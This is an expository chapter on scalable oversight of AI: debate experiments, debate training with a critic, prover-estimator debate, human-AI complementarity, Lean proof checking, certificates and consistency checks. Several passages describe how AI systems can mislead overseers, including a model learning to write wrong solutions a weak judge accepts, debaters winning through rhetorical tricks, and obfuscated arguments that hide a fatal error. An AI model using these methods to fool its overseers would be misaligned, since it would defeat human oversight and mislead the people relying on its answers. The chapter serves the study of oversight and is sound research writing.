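After 20 splits, the claimant is saying that one loan did not default. The judge opens that loan's file and sees that it did. In total, the judge has checked 20 additions and read one file. If the claimant had given the true count and split it honestly, the challenger would have had no wrong half to point to. Irving and colleagues use the same procedure to count prime numbers.

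A claim that something is optimal can take even fewer steps. If the claimant says that a courier's route is the shortest possible, the challenger wins by producing a shorter one, and the judge only has to compare two lengths. If the challenger can't find one, a shorter route may still exist.

Debate can also supply an idea that the judge lacks. Suppose the claimant says that retraining staff cut the error rate in the worst offices. The challenger replies that equally bad offices without retraining improved just as much. The judge may never have heard of regression to the mean, but can still compare the two sets of offices.

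Without debate, a judge who can do only short calculations can inspect a proposed answer and settle problems whose solutions are quick to check. Irving and colleagues showed that, in theory, the same judge could settle any problem in a much larger class, called PSPACE, by watching perfect debaters. This class includes finding the winner of a length-limited game of Go. In a small experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters chose the pixels. This left the harder question of how well people would judge debates, since people, unlike a classifier, get tired and can be swayed by a confident tone.

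### Do people add anything to the AI's answer?

In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than the model alone or people without its help. This seemed promising for oversight because the people had apparently learned when to doubt the model.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and suggested that people may simply have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. On questions of factual knowledge, people were less likely to be right if they had exchanged more than one round of messages with the model.

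That strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, without anyone catching an error by argument. Suppose a model would get 70 of 100 questions right, and a person knows the answers to 30, of which the model would get 20 right. The person answers those 30 and accepts the model's answers to the other 70, 50 of which are right, so together they score 80. Once a newer model can correctly answer every question the person can, the pair no longer outscores the model alone.

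The reanalysis isn't conclusive, because people probably talk for longer about harder questions, which would produce the same pattern. The reanalysis also doesn't explain why people did well on Bowman's other task, which tested understanding of long passages.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language, so that few participants would know the answers. In the first, 192 people each answered four questions with two options each. They made a guess, talked to a language model and answered again. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Its answers were correct on exactly three of the four questions. The participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% after it. They would have scored 75% by always accepting the model's answers.

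Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both options before talking to it. They were more accurate than the others when the model was wrong, but their final accuracy overall was not significantly higher (73% compared with 69%), and their stated probabilities were less accurate. When people answered correctly despite a wrong answer from the model, it was often because they had caught it contradicting itself, which would happen less with a more consistent model.

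The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. They all saw an AI's answers, which were again right 75% of the time, and its reasoning. Half also received a list, written by the same AI, of points to look up. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested points would have helped.

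More worryingly, doing the research made people in both groups more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. They may have looked up a few of its statements, found they were true and concluded that the whole answer was. Automation bias probably added to their confidence, since they knew the AI was usually right. Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored close to 90%, higher than any of the 106. Ten people are too few to show that the AI's answer kept the others from scoring higher, but the possibility is worth testing properly.

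In the published version, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) caution that these results provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general, because they tested only simple methods. The AI systems were also old. The results still show the value of comparing any form of assistance with simply accepting the AI's answer.

The fact-checking experiments in *Human-AI Complementarity* passed that test. The AI alone judged 87.7% of sentences correctly, and a majority vote of unaided people got 80.6% right. When people judged only the sentences the AI was least confident about, the combined accuracy was 89.3%. It rose to 91.3% when those people could also see the web pages and quotations the AI had found, but not its reasoning or verdict.

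The researchers also tried a simple debate, in which raters saw one AI-generated argument that a sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. These raters did no better than unaided raters, whether the AI's own verdict was right or wrong, so they may have ignored both arguments. Raters who saw only the evidence did significantly better than those who saw the debate.

Even the evidence stopped helping once the raters had more practice. The accuracy of unaided individuals across all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the sentences where the AI was unsure, showing these more experienced raters its reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than working alone. A company that tests a tool on new overseers should therefore test it again after a few months.

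### Debates with human judges

Most debate experiments use a different comparison, called consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer the experimenters assign. This answer is wrong half the time. The comparison shows what happens when an AI argues equally well for truth and falsehood, but it is easy for debate to beat, because a real adviser would usually be right more often.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views and half were sceptical. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while after consultancy it went from 61.4% to 60.0%. Consultancy was most harmful when the AI argued for a false answer against someone who had started out right, and about half of those people changed their minds.

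The judges' confidence was also more accurate after a debate. Their average Brier score, the squared-error penalty for probability forecasts, was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancy. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so the judges did slightly better than that after debates and clearly worse after consultancy.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used less familiar topics, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy again made no significant difference.

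The size of that gain is misleading. The debate group happened to start below 50%, and people who guessed again after reading would have moved back towards 50%. With about 90 judges in the group, the final 57.6% has a margin of error of about ±10 points, so the group's accuracy is not clearly better than a coin toss. Including people who read a debate as part of a group exercise brings accuracy to 61.3%, which makes the result more convincing.

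Carro and colleagues also tested ways of combining judges. Votes weighted by confidence were right 65.3% of the time, up from 45.8% before the debate. Discussion after the debate added nothing. Confidence was a useful sign of accuracy here, since judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time. By contrast, in the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, the freelancers became more confident in the AI's wrong answers after their research, perhaps because the AI had argued for only one side.

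In the same study, five commercial AI models acting as judges were right 85–93% of the time before they read any debate. An overseer who could trust one of those models would do far better to ask it than to judge a debate. Debate is for situations where nobody knows whether to trust the model. The human results so far suggest that people judge somewhat better with debate, but still not well.

A debater can also win by style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: repeating an early impression, adding jargon, padding the argument or reasoning fallaciously. The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (margin of error 2.9 to 14.2), and they worked for both true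 and false accusations. Only 30% of the judges could identify which side had used a trick, and those judges were less likely to rule for that side.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. This gap may exaggerate the effect of speaking order. There were only four stories, and the order was fixed within each, so the two in which that side spoke second may just have been harder. Judges who mentioned physical evidence when explaining their verdicts were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Asking judges to look for such evidence might help, though Liu and colleagues did not test this.

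### Training with a critic

The debaters in these experiments were not trained to win. Such training could make them better at exposing errors or at fooling judges, and in another experiment it did both.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker AI as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the model gradually learned to write wrong ones that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell after peaking at 72.6%. When the same model also learned to criticise its solutions, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. This stability matters more than the two-point gain, because a developer without the correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

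This worked only after the researchers limited the length of the critiques. In early runs without a limit, the critiques kept getting longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also stopped the critic from explaining complicated errors properly. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead models to fool the judge unless developers take such measures.

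Judges may also struggle to assess stronger debaters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best, but all four worked less well as the overseen system became stronger.

### Allowing for systematic human error

A judge can correct for a known bias, but correcting for errors is harder when nobody knows which questions the judge gets wrong. Geoffrey Irving has proposed a change to the rules of debate to address this. It assumes that people answer at most a fraction ε of questions wrongly. The challenger may change the human's answers to up to that fraction of questions, and the claimant must still win with the changed answers.

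Suppose people only ever answer 100 questions and ε is 5%, so the challenger can change five answers. A claim that needs all 100 answers to be "yes" will always lose, but one that needs only a majority will survive if 60 answers are "yes", since at least 55 will remain. If people are wrong on no more than five questions, an honest challenger can correct every mistake, so a false claim can't win by relying on them. With ideal debaters, the claimant wins only if some argument holds up against any five errors.

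The challenger has to choose which answers to rewrite without exceeding the limit. In Irving's version, the developers freeze a copy of the challenger at the start and ask it whether it would reject the human's answer to a given question. They can then test the copy on a random sample of questions to check that it rejects no more than 5% of the answers.

But a figure such as 5% depends on which questions it is measured on. People might answer 99% of ordinary medical questions correctly and get most questions about very small risks wrong. Debaters trained to win may learn to steer every debate towards small risks. If the developers set ε at 1% and measure it on ordinary questions, the challenger may be allowed to rewrite nearly every answer that matters, and even an honest claimant will lose. If they measure it on the questions that come up in debates, the challenger can change the answers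 to only 1% of them, although people get most of them wrong. Developers can learn from the records of trained debaters which questions come up, but not how often people answer them correctly.

An honest claimant may have trouble even without steering. Questions about one rare drug could make up less than 1% of medical questions, so the challenger could rewrite every answer about that drug.

It's also unclear how to choose ε. Developers could have teams of experts spend much longer on a sample of questions and count how often the ordinary judges were wrong. They could instead raise ε until the system stops being useful and then lower it a little, but that only finds the largest ε at which the system is still useful, which may be very different from how often people err.

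### Errors that nobody can find

Debate can fail even if the judge never makes a mistake. Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges. They reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate, which they called an obfuscated argument.

For example, suppose a dishonest claimant says that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two primes. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime, but nobody has published a fast way to find its factors. The claimant divides the possible values of the smaller factor into 100 ranges and says that each range contains no factor. The challenger knows that exactly one of these statements is false but can't tell which, so it will probably pick a range the claimant is right about and lose, even though both sides know the original claim is false.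 Something similar could happen with a long statistical analysis whose result is clearly wrong, if nobody can find the faulty line.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that an honest side can win with a realistic amount of computation. But the debaters must write out the whole argument in steps that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that such an argument may be far too long for an AI to produce, even if the AI's own working is short.

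*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a newer design in which the challenger does not have to find the error. One AI, the prover, divides a claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, says how likely the smaller claims are to be true, separately and in combination. To score points, the prover must pick one of the smaller claims and correctly say whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The prover then divides that claim, and the process repeats until a person judges the last one.

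In the example, the estimator says that exactly one of the 100 ranges contains a factor and that each is equally likely. The original claim is therefore certainly false, but each smaller claim has a 99% chance of being true. Suppose the prover picks a range and says that 99% is too low. In a simplified version of the scoring, it gains 0.01 if that range has no factor and loses 0.99 if it does. Its average gain is

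0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

The prover can't profit from an error that it can't find either, and the estimator can keep its correct verdict. More generally, the researchers prove that an estimator with somewhat more computing power than the prover can produce probabilities that the prover can't reliably fault.

The drawback of this protection is that the estimator can also spread doubt over the parts of a true claim. An honest prover is sure to win only if the argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts create only limited doubt about the conclusion. The researchers measure this with a number ρ. If each part has a probability of at most δ of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρδ of being wrong.

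Suppose 400 of 600 studies find that a drug works. That majority disappears only if at least 100 of the 400 are wrong. If a random 100 were always wrong, each of the 400 would have a 25% chance of being wrong and the majority would always disappear, so ρ is 100% divided by 25%, or 4. A conclusion that needs all 100 of its parts to be true is much more fragile. If one random part is always false, each part has only a 1% chance of being false but the conclusion always fails, so ρ is 100.

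Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that the method will reject some correct but fragile arguments, and regard this as erring on the side of safety. But rejecting them could be a serious loss in mathematics or software, where one wrong step can invalidate a whole proof or break a program. The rewards may also be too small to train on. With *d* levels of division, the honest prover's guaranteed average reward is 1/ρ^(*d*+1). For ρ = 4 and five levels, that is 1/4,096, which random variation in training could easily hide.

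The researchers have corrected their main theorem because they had defined stability incorrectly. The corrected proof still assumes that the person's final answer is true, so this method doesn't solve systematic human error. Irving's rule for that problem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and nobody has shown that it works with this method.

### Judging a hypothesis instead of each answer

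Some of what a model learns can't be traced to any single record. For example, a model may have learned a faint pattern from 10 million medical images, and a person couldn't confirm it through a debate about one image. Paul Christiano proposed a method for such cases called "learning the prior", which Elizabeth Barnes explains in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*. People judge a written hypothesis about the pattern instead of the model's answers.

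The procedure looks for a text *z* that does well on two counts. People must find it plausible before they see the data, and people who use it must be able to predict known cases. For cases *x*ᵢ with known outcomes *y*ᵢ, the best text has the highest value of

log P(*z*) + Σ log P(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, *z*),

where both probabilities are human judgements. Since people can't make millions of such judgements, developers train a model to imitate them. Once they have found the best text, they train a model to answer new questions as a person with that text would.

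Suppose a hospital usually X-rays its sickest patients with a portable machine that leaves a mark on the image. An ordinary model might learn that the mark means pneumonia, and then fail at a hospital with different machines. If that rule is written down as a hypothesis, people can reject it. Even if it fits the known cases 20 times better than "cloudy areas mean pneumonia", people may find it 1,000 times less plausible as a rule for other hospitals. Taken together, these favour the cloudy-areas rule by 50 to 1.

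Here, people using the text, or a model that imitates them, make the predictions, so they will predict badly if the text leaves out the real pattern. By contrast, when a model is asked to explain its own predictions, the explanation may have nothing to do with how it reached them.

The proposal still has large gaps. A text that captures everything a model learned from 10 million images might fill a library. People might then need decomposition or debate to judge it, which would bring back their problems. Splitting the text into pages wouldn't be enough, because whether one page is plausible may depend on the contents of all the others.

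People are also unreliable judges of plausibility. As in the Linda experiment, they might prefer an elaborate hypothesis to a simple one. They might also reject a true hypothesis because it seems strange. Before 2021, few radiologists would have believed that a chest X-ray reveals a patient's race. Enough data can outweigh such doubts, but only if somebody can put the pattern into words. The researchers who found the X-ray pattern could not say what the models were detecting.

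## Checking answers by proof, certificate and consistency

An overseer can sometimes confirm an answer without being able to find it or trusting whoever did. Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone with a calculator can check that 83 × 97 is right. If the number had a thousand digits, finding the factors could be beyond any computer, but multiplying them would still take a fraction of a second. The two factors are a certificate that the number isn't prime. A certificate is extra output that lets anyone confirm an answer by a simple mechanical check.

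Computer scientists call a yes/no problem NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that software can check quickly, and P if software can solve it quickly. Nobody knows whether the two classes are the same. If they were, finding an answer would never be much harder than checking it. Software could then efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof was not too long, as Lance Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026).

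Certificates suit an overseer whose intuition is useless, because checking them doesn't require intuition. A wrong answer has no valid certificate, so an overseer who accepts only answers with valid certificates will reject every wrong one, and *c* in the break-even calculation is 100%. If the system can certify all its right answers, *f* is zero, and the check does no harm however accurate the system is. The check works equally well against a system that is trying to deceive.

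### Proving that a plan is the best one

Suppose a factory makes *x* tonnes of one paint and *y* tonnes of another each day, and earns $3,000 and $2,000 a tonne. It wants to maximise 3*x* + 2*y*, in thousands of dollars. Machine time, pigment and demand impose three limits:

*x* + *y* ≤ 4, *x* + 3*y* ≤ 6, *x* ≤ 3.

Neither amount can be negative. The planning software offers *x* = 3 and *y* = 1, which earns 11. It is easy to confirm that this plan respects the limits. To show that no other plan earns more, the software supplies one more line: take the first limit twice and add the third. This gives

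2(*x* + *y*) + *x* ≤ 2 × 4 + 3, or 3*x* + 2*y* ≤ 11.

The left-hand side is the profit, so no permitted plan can earn more than 11. The overseer can conclude this without examining any of the infinitely many alternatives.

The same method works for any set of linear limits. Multiply the three limits by numbers *u*, *v* and *w*, none of them negative, and add them up:

(*u* + *v* + *w*)*x* + (*u* + 3*v*)*y* ≤ 4*u* + 6*v* + 3*w*.

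If *u* + *v* + *w* is at least 3 and *u* + 3*v* is at least 2, the left-hand side is at least as large as the profit, so the right-hand side is a ceiling on the profit. Multipliers of 3, 0 and 0 give a ceiling of 12, which is valid but too high to establish the maximum profit. Multipliers of 2, 0 and 1 give 11. Finding the lowest such ceiling is itself an optimization problem, called the dual. For linear problems that have a best plan, a theorem guarantees that the lowest ceiling equals the highest achievable value, so a certificate always exists.

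A certificate covers only the problem as somebody wrote it down. If the factory can sell just 2 tonnes of the first paint, the plan is wrong even though the proof is valid. A certificate also doesn't remove the optimizer's curse. The company choosing among 100 warehouse layouts could get a proof that the layout it chose had the highest estimated saving, but that estimate would still be about half a million dollars too high.

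### When a proof falls slightly short

Many practical problems aren't linear in this sense. For example, a courier can't make half a trip. The ceiling, or the floor when minimising, may then differ from the value of the best answer, but it can still be very useful.

A manager can calculate a lower limit on the length of a courier's route with simple arithmetic. The route must enter and leave every stop, so its length is at least half the total you get by adding up the two shortest legs at each stop, including the depot. If those legs add up to 116 km, no route can be shorter than 58 km. If the software offers a route of 61 km, a better one could save at most 3 km, or about 5%. This difference between an answer and its proven limit is called the optimality gap. Nobody could judge the route that closely by eye, but a manager who knows the gap can decide whether 3 km is worth another hour of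 computing.

A large gap between an answer and the lower bound doesn't show that the answer is bad, since the bound may be too low. Better methods raise the bound. In 2009, David Applegate and colleagues published a proof that a particular tour of 85,900 points was the shortest possible.

Certifying algorithms are programs that return a certificate with every answer. Suppose a manager wants to split staff into two shifts so that no two people who have quarrelled work together. If a split exists, the program returns it. If none exists, it returns an odd number of people in a ring, each of whom has quarrelled with the next. The shifts would have to alternate around the ring, but because the number is odd, the last person would end up on the same shift as the first. Every impossible case contains such a ring, so the manager can check either answer.

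With three shifts, a valid split is just as easy to check. But nobody knows of a kind of short certificate that exists whenever a split is impossible. A small change to a problem can leave an overseer unable to check a "no", and the wording often gives no sign of this.

### How a computer checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems write mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for software to check. For example, a user can define a number *n* as odd if *n* = 2*k* + 1 for some whole number *k*. A proof that 3 is odd then gives *k* = 1 and the equation 3 = 2 × 1 + 1. Longer proofs combine many such steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the definitions and a few standard axioms.

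In *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) compare these proofs to the certificates used in cryptography. The kernel, which has about 8,000 lines of code, is the only part that anyone has to trust. An AI can search for a proof by any method, however unreliable, because the kernel will reject any invalid proof.

The method also applies to software. Amazon's Cedar system decides who may access what, and a company would want a single rule denying a request to override every rule allowing it. Testers can try thousands of combinations of rules, but a proof covers every possible combination. According to Freer and Subramanian, work on proving properties of Cedar uncovered four bugs that testing had missed.

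In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, reports that OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers because of a sign error. None of the three came with Lean code. Three is a small number, but a tired reader can easily miss a sign error that Lean's kernel would catch.

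### Proofs that experts did not expect

Several results from that autumn contradicted what many specialists believed, which makes them a good test of checking against intuition.

The logic problem 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false for *n* variables can satisfy a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ attempts. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, from 1999, is that every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed *c* above zero. Researchers relied on it to argue that many other problems are hard. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the hypothesis, with a proof checked in Lean.

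According to Fortnow's account in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the main factor in the new algorithm's running time is 2 raised to a power of about

*n* × (log log *n*) / √(log *n*).

The Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound, in which log log *n* is squared. The table shows what multiplies *n* in each case, omitting constant factors.

| log₂ *n* | Written proof | Lean proof |
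|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 4 |
| 256 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 65,536 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 16,777,216 | 0.006 | 0.14 |

Both columns eventually fall below any fixed *c*, so either bound refutes the hypothesis, but they fall that low only for extremely large problems. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm with the better bound tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

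The other result concerns the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies and is used in MRI scanners and mobile phones. Since 1965, the standard method has needed about *N* log *N* operations for *N* samples. An OpenAI paper in early October had already gone slightly below that, though only in what Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, calls "some VERY theoretical sense". On 24 November, OpenAI proved that the number of operations needed is about *N*√(log *N*). *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) explains that this holds for linear circuits, a model in which each operation forms a weighted sum of two earlier values. The proof shows that a linear circuit can reach this figure, up to a tiny extra power of the logarithm, and that none can do substantially better.

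Expert confidence was a poor guide in this area. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues' "extreme confidence" that the number of steps a computer needs to multiply two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers would grow roughly as *n*². OpenAI proved that it grows roughly as *n* to the power 9/4. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes a note from about two years earlier on why people believed that no algorithm for finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero could be much faster than the known one. The note gives little reason except that many people had tried and failed, and it says that this isn't mathematical evidence. That conjecture was also disproved in October 2026.

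Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuition would predict this, since someone who believes no fast method exists may wait a whole career for feedback. An overseer who had rejected these proofs because the experts disagreed would have been wrong in each case.

### What people still had to judge

The kernel checked whether the proofs were valid, but it could not check whether the formal statements meant what people took them to mean. Popular AI's *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026) explains that, for 3-SAT, reviewers had to confirm that the Lean code described the ordinary problem and used the usual definitions of a machine and of running time. Szeider read the statement and concluded that it correctly expressed the intended result for the weaker bound. The Lean proof does not cover the sharper bound in the written paper.

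For the Fourier transform, Maier found that the definitions were short and readable and matched the paper, except that the Lean code left out a corollary on multiplying polynomials. An outsider rebuilt the proof within a day, and the build took about four hours on their computer. The outsider also changed the exponent in the statement from one half to one third, which is wrong, and confirmed that the software rejected it.

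People also had to work out the consequences, which were smaller than the headlines might suggest. The 3-SAT algorithm doesn't help the courier because, as Fortnow notes, rewriting a route-planning problem as 3-SAT adds so many variables that the gain disappears. He also warns that results that depended on the old hypothesis have lost their support but may still be true. Hospitals have no reason to change their scanners' software either. The linear-circuit model ignores the time spent moving data, which dominates in practice, and for a million samples the possible saving is at most a factor of four or five, even before accounting for constant factors.

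### When the formal statement is wrong

Xena gives an example of how easily a statement can be written incorrectly. Fermat's Last Theorem states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. This error is fairly harmless because it makes the statement false, so nobody will be able to prove it and somebody will find out why.

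A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Karazoupis (2026) made one deliberately in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Goldbach's conjecture, which is unproved, says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0. A version of the conjecture that requires two primes whose sum *minus* the target is zero therefore accepts 3 and 3 for every even target from 6 upwards. All six kernel checks correctly passed the proof, because this statement is true, but it is not Goldbach's conjecture. Testing it on 20 would have revealed the mistake, since it accepts 3 and 3, which add up to 6.

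Sometimes readers assume that a proof covers more than it does, even though nobody has made a mistake. Xena estimates that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. The paper on multiplying tables of numbers also implies a limit on ordinary circuits built from AND and OR gates. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) found that the Lean code proved this limit for a different kind of network, and that the step from there to ordinary circuits was argued only in prose. The auditors then wrote a Lean proof of that step.

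The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends a procedure for proofs that might be dishonest, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. Someone trustworthy writes the statement in a separate file and leaves the proof blank. The AI supplies the proof. A tool called comparator then checks that the AI has not altered the statement or any definition it depends on, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and, in its strictest setting, that several independently written kernels accept the proof. The extra kernels are useful because Lean's own kernel has had at least one serious bug.

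With this procedure, the people in charge have to understand only the statement. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, while the theorem fits on one line. But some statements are long too. Another company, Axiom, used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem in algebra whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of these definitions. An organisation that asks an AI to prove something about its payment software could easily end up with a flawless proof of a specification that nobody has read closely.

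It seems wise to write the statement to be proved before the AI starts work, and to test it on cases with known answers, as with the number 20. Both tasks need someone who knows the subject, but that person doesn't have to be able to follow the proof.

### Whether a checked proof is enough

A Lean proof may also differ from the written proof it accompanies. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes an example in which a user gave a chatbot a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). The chatbot was supposed to translate the argument into Lean, but it returned a correct proof instead. The user could have concluded that the original argument was sound.

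Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In one, the written paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the Lean code needs five. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, but the mismatch still matters a good deal to someone who wants to reuse a step from the paper.

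DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, object to the whole approach. They have argued since 1979 that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and using it, and they regard OpenAI's 722 papers as pollution that will exhaust human attention. They are right that checking a proof doesn't produce understanding, and to worry about specifications. But an overseer usually needs to know whether a claim is true, and on that question the autumn's results favour trusting the kernel over the experts' shared intuition. Understanding can also come later. Within days of the 3-SAT result, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted simpler proofs for people to read.

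### Testing answers against each other

Many questions have no proof and no outcome yet, but an overseer can still ask related questions and check whether the answers are consistent. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed this in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) for systems that may be better than any human judge.

In chess, for example, a position and its left-right mirror image are equivalent once neither player can castle, so an engine should evaluate them equally. An overseer can check this without knowing who is winning. Fluri and colleagues found equivalent positions to which a chess engine gave opposing evaluations. They also found that GPT-4 sometimes predicted a worse sports record for a later year than for an earlier one, which is impossible. An AI judge granted one defendant bail only after the researchers had added a felony to the defendant's criminal record.

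The consistency rules for probabilities come from arithmetic. The table shows four of the consistency rules in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), with examples about a company that might default on its debts. F is the forecaster's probability.

| Check | Rule | Answers that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 | 70% that it defaults, 50% that it doesn't |
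| Paraphrase | F(P) = F(Q) if P and Q mean the same | 20% that it "defaults", 30% that it "fails to pay" |
| Consequence | F(P) ≤ F(Q) if P implies Q | 12% by the end of 2027, 9% by the end of 2028 |
| And/or | F(P) + F(Q) = F(P or Q) + F(P and Q) | 20% for each of two companies, 25% for at least one, 5% for both |

A failed check proves that at least one answer is wrong, though not which. It also proves, before the outcome is known, that the forecaster could do better whatever happens. Lowering the 70% and 50% in the first row by 10 points each makes them add up to 100%. This reduces the total Brier penalty from 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34 to 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 if the company defaults, and from 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74 to 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72 if it doesn't.

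The rules also need to be right. Arithmetic and the rules of chess are safe, but "a longer criminal record should never help" is a judgement about justice, and similar rules about the world can be false. Rich Caruana and colleagues described hospital data in which pneumonia patients with asthma died less often, apparently because doctors treated them more aggressively. A model that predicted this would be accurate but would fail a test based on the rule that asthma can't make a pneumonia patient safer. The failure would still be worth investigating, because the model would be dangerous if a hospital used it to decide whom to send home.

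### Why passing proves little

A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes all four checks in the table. The negation check gives 50 + 50 = 100, and the and/or check gives 50 + 50 = 50 + 50. A chess engine that rates every position as equal also passes the mirror test. In a more realistic case, a bank's model might use a default rate of 1% for borrowers when the true rate is 5%. Its probabilities could all be consistent with each other even though nearly all of them were too low.

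Failing a check can be much stronger evidence than passing one. Suppose one forecasting system in five is seriously flawed, and that 30% of flawed systems and 5% of sound ones fail a batch of checks. By Bayes' rule, a failure raises the chance of a serious flaw from 20% to 60%, while a pass lowers it only to about 16%.

Daniel Paleka and colleagues, who built the forecasting checks, found that more consistent language models also tended to forecast more accurately, as measured by Brier scores once the outcomes were known. Consistency could therefore help someone choose between forecasting systems when the outcomes won't be known for years. The link may weaken once developers train for consistency. A model can pass the negation check by subtracting its answer to "P" from 100% to get its answer to "not P", even if it has no information about P. Asking the questions in separate sessions makes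 this harder, but a model that always gives the same wrong answer will still pass.

### Questions that allow no certificate

No calculation can prove that a particular applicant will repay a loan or that a prisoner will not reoffend, because the facts in the file don't determine the outcome. A proof could establish at most a probability, and the right probability depends on how the world behaves. Open-ended plans, such as a city's transport plan, are hard to certify for a different reason. To prove that one plan is the best, somebody would have to write down every permitted plan and a formula for how good each is, and most of the disagreement would be about the formula. Debate can still bring out arguments on such questions, but the judge's verdict doesn't prove that the answer is correct.

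An AI may fail to find a proof even when one exists, so requiring certificates means rejecting some correct answers. That may be acceptable for a payment system, but requiring certificates for medical diagnosis would mean rejecting every answer.

Proofs can certify parts of an uncertain judgement. A bank could demand proof that its software applied the scoring formula correctly, that no other formula of the same kind fits its past loans better, and that an applicant's address had no effect on the score. These proofs would not show that the next applicant will repay.

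## Scoring outcomes, auditing samples and assigning cases

Overseers who can't judge single cases can still measure how well a system does over many. For example, nobody can prove that a particular borrower will repay, but a bank can count how many of its last 2,000 borrowers did. Overseers can then use the results to decide which cases to leave to the system and which to give to a person.

### Scoring predictions against outcomes

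The simplest method is to record every prediction and score it once the outcome is known. Suppose a model gives each of 2,000 borrowers a 5% chance of default. If the model is right and the defaults are independent, 100 borrowers will default, give or take 20. If 150 do, the model is probably wrong, even though nobody could have found the fault in any one file. But defaults rise together in a recession, so the bank should check whether other lenders also had more defaults that year before it concludes that the model is wrong.

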